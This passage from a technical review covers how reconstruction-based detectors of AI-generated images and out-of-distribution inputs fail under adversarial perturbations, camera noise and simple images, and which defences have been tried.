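Demchenko and colleagues write that both successors detect unaltered fakes better than AEROBLADE does, although they publish the AUCs only as curves.

Results without an attacker vary widely with the test images. *RIGID* (2024), which checks how much a little added noise changes an image's representation, reports an average precision more than 25% higher than AEROBLADE's. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists dependence on the reconstructing model and the computation needed to run a diffusion model among the main limits of detection by reconstruction. Newer detectors tend to use reconstruction alongside other evidence. *RED* (2026) combines features of the original image with reconstructions at several levels of detail, and reports the highest average accuracy of the detectors it compares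 on six benchmarks.

### Accuracy near zero with full knowledge

In April 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE against an attacker who knows the detector completely. They fitted each detector separately to four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX), which gave twelve combinations. Each test set contained 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of all twelve to nearly 0%.

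An accuracy of 0% on a balanced set means that the attack made the detector classify every fake as a photograph and every photograph as a fake. The second result could matter to someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture. It is also a problem for detectors that follow the usual rule of flagging inputs with high error, because it shows that a small change can lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error as well as raise it.

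AEROBLADE was slightly more robust than DIRE to smaller changes. With changes of 1/255, it still classified about 20% of the images correctly after 100 attack steps, while DIRE failed almost immediately.

### What 50% means when the attacker is guessing

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether images attacked against one detector also fooled another. In the hardest test for the attacker, the target detector used a different detection method and was trained on images from a different generator. Average accuracy was between 49.3% and 52.0% for every pair of methods.

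The detectors scored about 50% because they mostly gave every image the same label, not because they guessed at random. On a set that is half real and half fake, one label for everything is right half the time. When Jiang and colleagues fed the detectors pure noise, AEROBLADE labelled all of it real, and the version of DIRE trained on ADM images labelled all of it fake.

A forger benefits if a transferred attack makes a detector call everything real, because every forgery gets through. If the attack makes the detector call everything fake, the detector still catches every forgery but also mislabels any photographs altered in the same way. An average of 50% doesn't distinguish these two failures. It also depends on a fixed threshold, so it can't show whether attacked fakes still rank below attacked photographs, which an AUC would measure.

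Random noise with the same perturbation budget as the transferred attacks left DIRE about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75% accurate on FLUX images, so the attacks did more than add noise.

### A fake that looks real because it has left the manifold

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer published a narrower study in August 2026 that shows the mechanism more clearly. Ricker and Fischer had helped design AEROBLADE. The team tested AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD's image score on 100 photographs and 300 images generated by Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and altered only the generated images.

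The latent attack moves the image's latent as far as possible from its original position, while the pixel attack directly increases the distance between the image and its reconstruction. Neither attack targets a particular detector. For all three detectors, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. With about 100 images in each class, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. Small differences between the detectors therefore mean little, but the overall fall is far too large to be chance.

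The line from the first section shows why a small change is enough. Suppose that generated images lie exactly on the line, photographs lie about 0.02 away from it, and the autoencoder returns the nearest point on the line. A fake at (1, 0) then has an error of 0, and a photograph at (1, 0.02) has an error of 0.02. Moving the fake to (1, 0.02) gives it the same error as the photograph, and moving it to (1, 0.04) raises its error to 0.04, which makes it look more real than the photograph.

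The perturbation has pushed the fake off the manifold, and the detector treats distance from the manifold as a sign that an image is real. The geometry that Chen and colleagues relied on to protect their robot detector therefore helps the attacker here. If the decoder's surface has 4,096 dimensions in an image space of 196,608, about 98% of the squared length of a small random change would point off the surface. This figure only illustrates the imbalance, because a real autoencoder does not return the nearest point. Still, a forger does not need to find a rare direction or make the image more natural.

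An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which autoencoder the detector uses, either. Demchenko and colleagues found that attacks built with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another. Light JPEG compression weakened the attacks a little, but stronger compression did not restore detection.

It is less certain whether people would notice the changes. Demchenko and colleagues report no test with human viewers. They call the changes imperceptible in the abstract, but later describe the pixel attack as more apparent. At 3/255, the pixel attack's LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack.

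### The signal-to-noise explanation

Jiang and colleagues blame the weakness on how small the useful signal is. If φ(x) is the error that a detector extracts from an image x, and x′ is the attacked image, they measure

ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

For DIRE, ρ was about 0.9 on average, so the attack's change to the error map was nearly as large as the map itself. For LaRE², ρ was lower. AEROBLADE's values were uneven between photographs and fakes, because an attacker can lower a photograph's error only to zero, which caps ρ at 1, but can raise a fake's error without that limit.

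Subtracting a good reconstruction from an image removes nearly everything the two share and leaves only a faint remainder. An image classifier can rely on large shapes and colours, but these detectors have only that remainder. The explanation is therefore plausible, but ρ measures how far the attack moved the error and does not prove why the detector was so easy to move.

### Two defences that mostly failed

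Jiang and colleagues first tried to defend the detectors by repairing each image with a diffusion model before testing it. Accuracy under attack stayed near 50% in most cases. The repair also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A photograph that has passed through a generative model is partly generated, so the repair erases the difference that the detectors rely on.

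The second defence was adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples. AEROBLADE has no classifier to train, so they applied it only to the other two:

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
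| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

LaRE² still scored 90.3% on FLUX images under a 100-step attack with the full budget of 8/255, making it an exception to the claim that these detectors cannot be defended. However, a test with one kind of attack can't establish that it is robust.

Jiang and colleagues explain the gap between the two detectors by their signal-to-noise ratios. The attack disturbed LaRE²'s errors less than DIRE's, and least on FLUX. Two other differences could explain the gap. LaRE²'s classifier sees the image as well as the error map, so it may have learned to rely on the image. The detectors were also trained differently. To save computing time, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE on error maps that they disturbed directly, by at most 0.0089 per value. An attack on the image itself may change those maps by much more. Training both detectors on fully attacked images, with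 and without the image as a classifier input, would separate these explanations.

### A denoiser that notices the change

RDD's second part, S_latent, measures how well a diffusion model denoises the image's latent. Demchenko and colleagues left it out of their main tests because S_image is the usual choice for images from latent diffusion models. They then tested the full detector on 100 Midjourney images, using Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder and denoiser.

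With little or no perturbation, S_latent had an AUC near 0.5 because the denoiser's errors were about the same on the latents of photographs and of Midjourney images. The AUC rose as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved the Midjourney latents away from those the denoiser had learned, which increased its errors on them.

The two halves of RDD respond to the same displacement in opposite ways. An attacked fake is harder for the autoencoder to rebuild, so that check is more likely to classify it as a photograph. The fake is also harder to denoise, which makes the denoiser check less likely to do so, because the latents of ordinary photographs are easy to denoise. As in the earlier sections, a large denoising error is a sign that someone has tampered with the input. The denoiser's rising AUC is also the best evidence in the study that the attacks push images off a manifold, since the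 fall in the autoencoder's AUC shows only that the reconstruction got worse.

Adding S_latent improved RDD's overall performance under attack. It helped substantially against the latent attack but much less against the pixel attack, which was the stronger of the two in the main tests. This is probably because the latent attack shifts the latent as far as it can, and the denoiser operates only on the latent. The pixel attack targets the final image and may be able to spoil the reconstruction with a smaller or less unusual shift in the latent.

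Neither attack was designed to keep S_latent normal. A forger who knew about S_latent would want an image whose latent the denoiser still accepts but the decoder turns into a poor copy of the image. Such images exist, since photographs have both properties, but Demchenko and colleagues did not test whether a small change to a fake can produce one.

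## Harmless inputs that raise alarms and strange inputs that pass

An unaltered image can have a high enough reconstruction error to raise a false alarm, most simply because of camera noise. Noise with a standard deviation of four grey levels out of 255 moves an image of 3,072 values by about 0.87, as far as the largest perturbation within a budget of 4/255. Almost all of this noise points off the data manifold, so an ideal denoiser would change the noisy photograph about as much as an attacked one, even though the noise rarely fools a classifier.

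### Telling noisy images from attacked ones

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, built a detector meant to ignore such noise. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which rebuilds an image using a class label. At test time, the label comes from the classifier under attack. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the autoencoder rebuilds the cat using the label "dog", and the error is large. A noisy cat usually keeps its correct label, so the error stays small. The first section illustrated this label-aware check with two rings.

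Random noise raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3% on MNIST digits and from 8.9% to 9.4% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector barely reacted to it either, with an AUC of 0.52 for noisy against clean digits and 0.514 for photographs. On attacked photographs its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. Kalaria and colleagues also measured the reconstruction errors of three older systems on MNIST, including two designed to repair images rather than detect attacks (PuVAE and Defense-GAN). Every AUC compares the altered digits with clean ones:

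| Alteration | MagNet | PuVAE | Defense-GAN | Conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Projected gradient descent, budget 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Single-step attack, straight-line distance 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

PuVAE scores noisy digits as more suspicious than digits from the single-step attack, so raising its threshold to accept the noisy digits would also let most of those attacks through. There is no direct comparison of noisy and attacked images, but for the conditional autoencoder such a comparison should give nearly the same AUCs as the last column, because that model scores noisy digits almost the same as clean ones.

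The test was fairly easy. The noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, so its typical size was only 58% of the maximum, whereas gradient attacks tend to change many pixels by the maximum amount. The test also used only one kind of noise at one strength and did not include blur, poor light or heavy compression. The label may not be the only reason the conditional autoencoder is insensitive to noise. The autoencoder compresses a photograph's 3,072 values into 128, so its errors on clean photographs are probably large enough to hide a little noise. Testing it on noisy images with wrong labels and attacked images with correct ones would show how much the label contributes.

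Even a modest AUC for distinguishing noisy digits from clean ones can mean many more false alarms. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions of equal width and the threshold is set so that 5% of clean digits raise an alarm. MagNet would then flag about 11% of noisy digits and PuVAE about 21%. If most images in use are noisy, the false-alarm rate is two to four times the rate measured on clean digits. Because attacks are rare, nearly all the extra alarms are false.

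The calibration set therefore has to contain the noise, blur, compression and lighting that the detector will encounter in use, in roughly the same proportions. Calibrating this way makes the detector miss more attacks. Under the same assumptions, raising MagNet's threshold until only 5% of noisy digits trigger it would cut its detection of the single-step attack from about 41% to 26%. A system that can measure its conditions, such as a camera that records its light sensitivity, could use a separate threshold for each condition and avoid this loss in good light.

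### Simple images that a model has never seen

The opposite error is to pass an input unlike anything in the training data. Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection. They usually train a model on one set of images and test whether its scores separate new images of the same kind from images from a different set.

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, added noise to each image at 100 strengths, up to one that left nothing of the image, and had a diffusion model reconstruct it each time. They measured the error of each reconstruction by squared error and by LPIPS, the distance based on a classifier's internal values. To put the 200 results on one scale, they converted each to the number of standard deviations from its average on held-out familiar images, then averaged them. The table gives AUCs for some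 of their 15 pairs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA celebrity faces.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Autoencoder, squared error | Diffusion, squared error | Diffusion, LPIPS | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.505 |

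The first two rows use the same two datasets with the roles exchanged. An autoencoder trained on house numbers fails to reproduce animals and vehicles, which is what a defender wants. But one trained on animals and vehicles reproduces house numbers better than animals and vehicles almost every time. Graham and colleagues explain that house numbers have simpler textures, and a model that can rebuild complicated images can also rebuild simple ones.

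Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this can happen even with a perfect denoiser. Let p be the density of the familiar data and q that of the unfamiliar data, and let p_σ and q_σ be the same densities after adding noise of size σ. If the best denoiser for the familiar data reconstructs noised inputs of both kinds, then

mean error on unfamiliar − mean error on familiar = (U_q − U_p) + σ⁴ · E‖∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ‖²,

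where the average E is over noised unfamiliar inputs. U_p is the uncertainty (variance) that remains about a familiar input after the best possible denoising, and U_q is the same for an unfamiliar input and a denoiser trained on unfamiliar data. The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser, and it is never negative. But if the unfamiliar data are much easier to denoise, U_q − U_p is negative and can outweigh the penalty.

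A denoiser can have a lower error on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones if the unfamiliar images are smoother. Suppose each pixel value varies around 0 with variance 1 in familiar images and 0.01 in the smoother ones. With added noise of σ = 0.5, the best denoiser for the familiar images multiplies every noisy value by 0.8. Its mean squared error per value is 0.200 on familiar images and 0.160 on smooth ones. Using this denoiser on smooth images, rather than the best one for them, adds 0.151 to the error, but the lowest achievable error is 0.190 lower for smooth images than for familiar ones. When errors are averaged over 3,072 independent values, the difference of 0.04 would give nearly every smooth image a lower error than every familiar one. Testing without added noise doesn't help, since this denoiser changes a typical familiar value by 0.2 and a typical smooth one by 0.02. A blank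 or overexposed frame could therefore pass the test with or without added noise.

Changing how the error is measured can correct the ranking. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called "Lift, Map, Detect", which hides half of the image behind a checkerboard mask and has a diffusion model fill in the missing squares. It repeats this ten times and takes the median LPIPS distance from the original. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting house numbers was 0.992 using LPIPS but 0.155 using squared error.

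Setting a threshold on familiar images fixes the false-alarm rate but does not reveal these misses. Testers also need to run the detector on simple inputs, such as blank frames and plain walls. If those score unusually low, a two-sided threshold would catch them, but the calibration set must include the plain scenes the system legitimately encounters so that an ordinary view of the sky does not trigger a false alarm.

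### New objects in familiar-looking photographs

Even with LPIPS, Liu and colleagues' method had trouble with the harder problem of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but photographs of the same size and general appearance. Its AUC was 0.607 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 was not, and 0.568 when the roles were reversed. If the scores for both datasets were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.607 would mean catching about one unfamiliar image in ten at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A denoiser that can rebuild fur, metal and grass can reproduce an animal or vehicle of a kind it has never seen.

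Newer detectors do better here by measuring something besides reconstruction error, though they often do worse elsewhere. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the denoiser's remaining uncertainty about the clean image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that EigenScore has an AUC of 0.880 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.810 on house numbers. That paper's own detector, which runs diffusion models on the outputs of several image encoders rather than on pixels, scored 0.942 on CIFAR-100 and 0.951 on house numbers. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, however, it scored 0.806 on house numbers, against 0.985 for Liu and colleagues' older method. Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a measure of how much the network's internal values change when the input changes slightly,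 and report an average AUC about 6 points above the strongest competitors.

### The space between clusters

Many datasets consist of separate groups, such as the digits 0 to 9. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove that a common type of generative model cannot reproduce this separation. The model draws a random point from a simple distribution, usually a single Gaussian, and maps it to a data point with a continuous function G. The region where a Gaussian's density exceeds some level is one solid piece, and a continuous function can stretch and bend it but cannot split it. If the data form two pieces, the model's output must therefore also include points that connect them.

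The theorem compares the region where the data have a density of at least λ with the region where the model's output does. If the model starts from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have separate pieces, then for a suitable λ the two regions have different numbers of pieces. The model therefore gives some point a density of at least λ where the data's density is below λ. The result holds however the model is trained, provided the pieces lie far enough apart compared with the noise in the data.

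Jang and colleagues trained a model on the two moons, a pair of interlocking half-circles in the plane, using 1,000 slightly noisy points from each. Starting from one Gaussian, the model joined the moons with a strip of points that belong to neither. The moons stayed apart when the model started from two Gaussians, one for each moon, and used the class labels in training.

They then used the models to repair inputs rather than detect them. They shifted points 0.2 away from the moons and searched for the nearest point that the model could generate. The repaired points were on average 0.65 from the originals with the single-Gaussian model, which is farther than the shift itself, and 0.15 with the two-Gaussian model. Part of that improvement came from starting a separate search on each moon, so the bridge doesn't explain all of it.

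A detector built on the single-Gaussian model would accept the bridge, because the model can reproduce every point on it. This could have serious consequences, for example when a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If the predicted futures for the two routes form separate clusters, one path between the clusters runs through the obstacle.

Applying a denoiser directly to the input being tested leaves a related blind spot, like the one between the arms of Alain and Bengio's spiral. Its width depends on the noise level, σ. If the data are just the two numbers −1 and 1, equally common, the best denoiser turns an input y into tanh(y/σ²). It leaves the midpoint, 0, unchanged at every noise level. At σ = 0.3 the blind spot is tiny, since the denoiser moves 0.05 by 0.45 and barely moves the clean points. At σ = 1 it moves the clean points by 0.24 and every point between them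 by less, so the whole gap looks more normal than the data.

No threshold on high scores can remove this blind spot, because points in the gap can score as low as clean ones. A lower noise level narrows it, as does a separate model or threshold for each class if the detector knows which class to check. Calibration data should cover every cluster, since a rare class with complicated images may otherwise cause most of the false alarms.

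The mismatch can also help a detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues) uses normalizing flows, generative models that can in theory be run backwards without loss. To fit data shaped differently from a Gaussian, a flow has to stretch space very steeply in places. Rounding errors grow there, so the flow doesn't return the input exactly, and the reconstruction error is the detection score. The method adds a penalty when the flow maps an input to an unusual distance from the centre of its Gaussian.

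### Unfamiliar and harmful inputs

The flow detector's results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data also show that you can learn little from a single score about the kind of problem. Osada and colleagues tested 1,024 familiar images against 1,024 others each time, and report AUCs of 0.936 for celebrity faces, 0.957 for photographs from another collection, 0.922 for a weak gradient attack and 1.000 for one type of pure noise. This consistency is useful for rejecting anything unusual, but an operator who sees a high score can't tell whether to suspect an attacker, clean the lens or collect more training data.

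*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limitation applies to any single score. If different inputs can share a score, at least two different unfamiliar distributions have exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar data. A threshold flags inputs from either one no more often than clean inputs, and no test based on that score can tell the two apart. The proof constructs these distributions artificially, so it doesn't show that the scores of noise and attacks overlap in practice.

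Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors based on classifiers rather than denoisers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Flipped photographs and images altered by a single-step attack both scored close to ordinary images, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as much stranger. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of unfamiliarity, but it doesn't separate harmless flipped photographs from harmful attacked ones. They propose recording several kinds of reconstruction error at many noise levels, and report that the resulting pattern can both detect a change and identify its type.

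To measure harm, a tester has to check how the input affects the system that uses it. For a classifier, the tester should record whether noisy, flipped and attacked images change the label, and count alarms separately for those that do and those that don't. For the robot's world model, the tester could start by running the random-noise test that its designers left out and recording whether the noise makes the planner choose a different movement.
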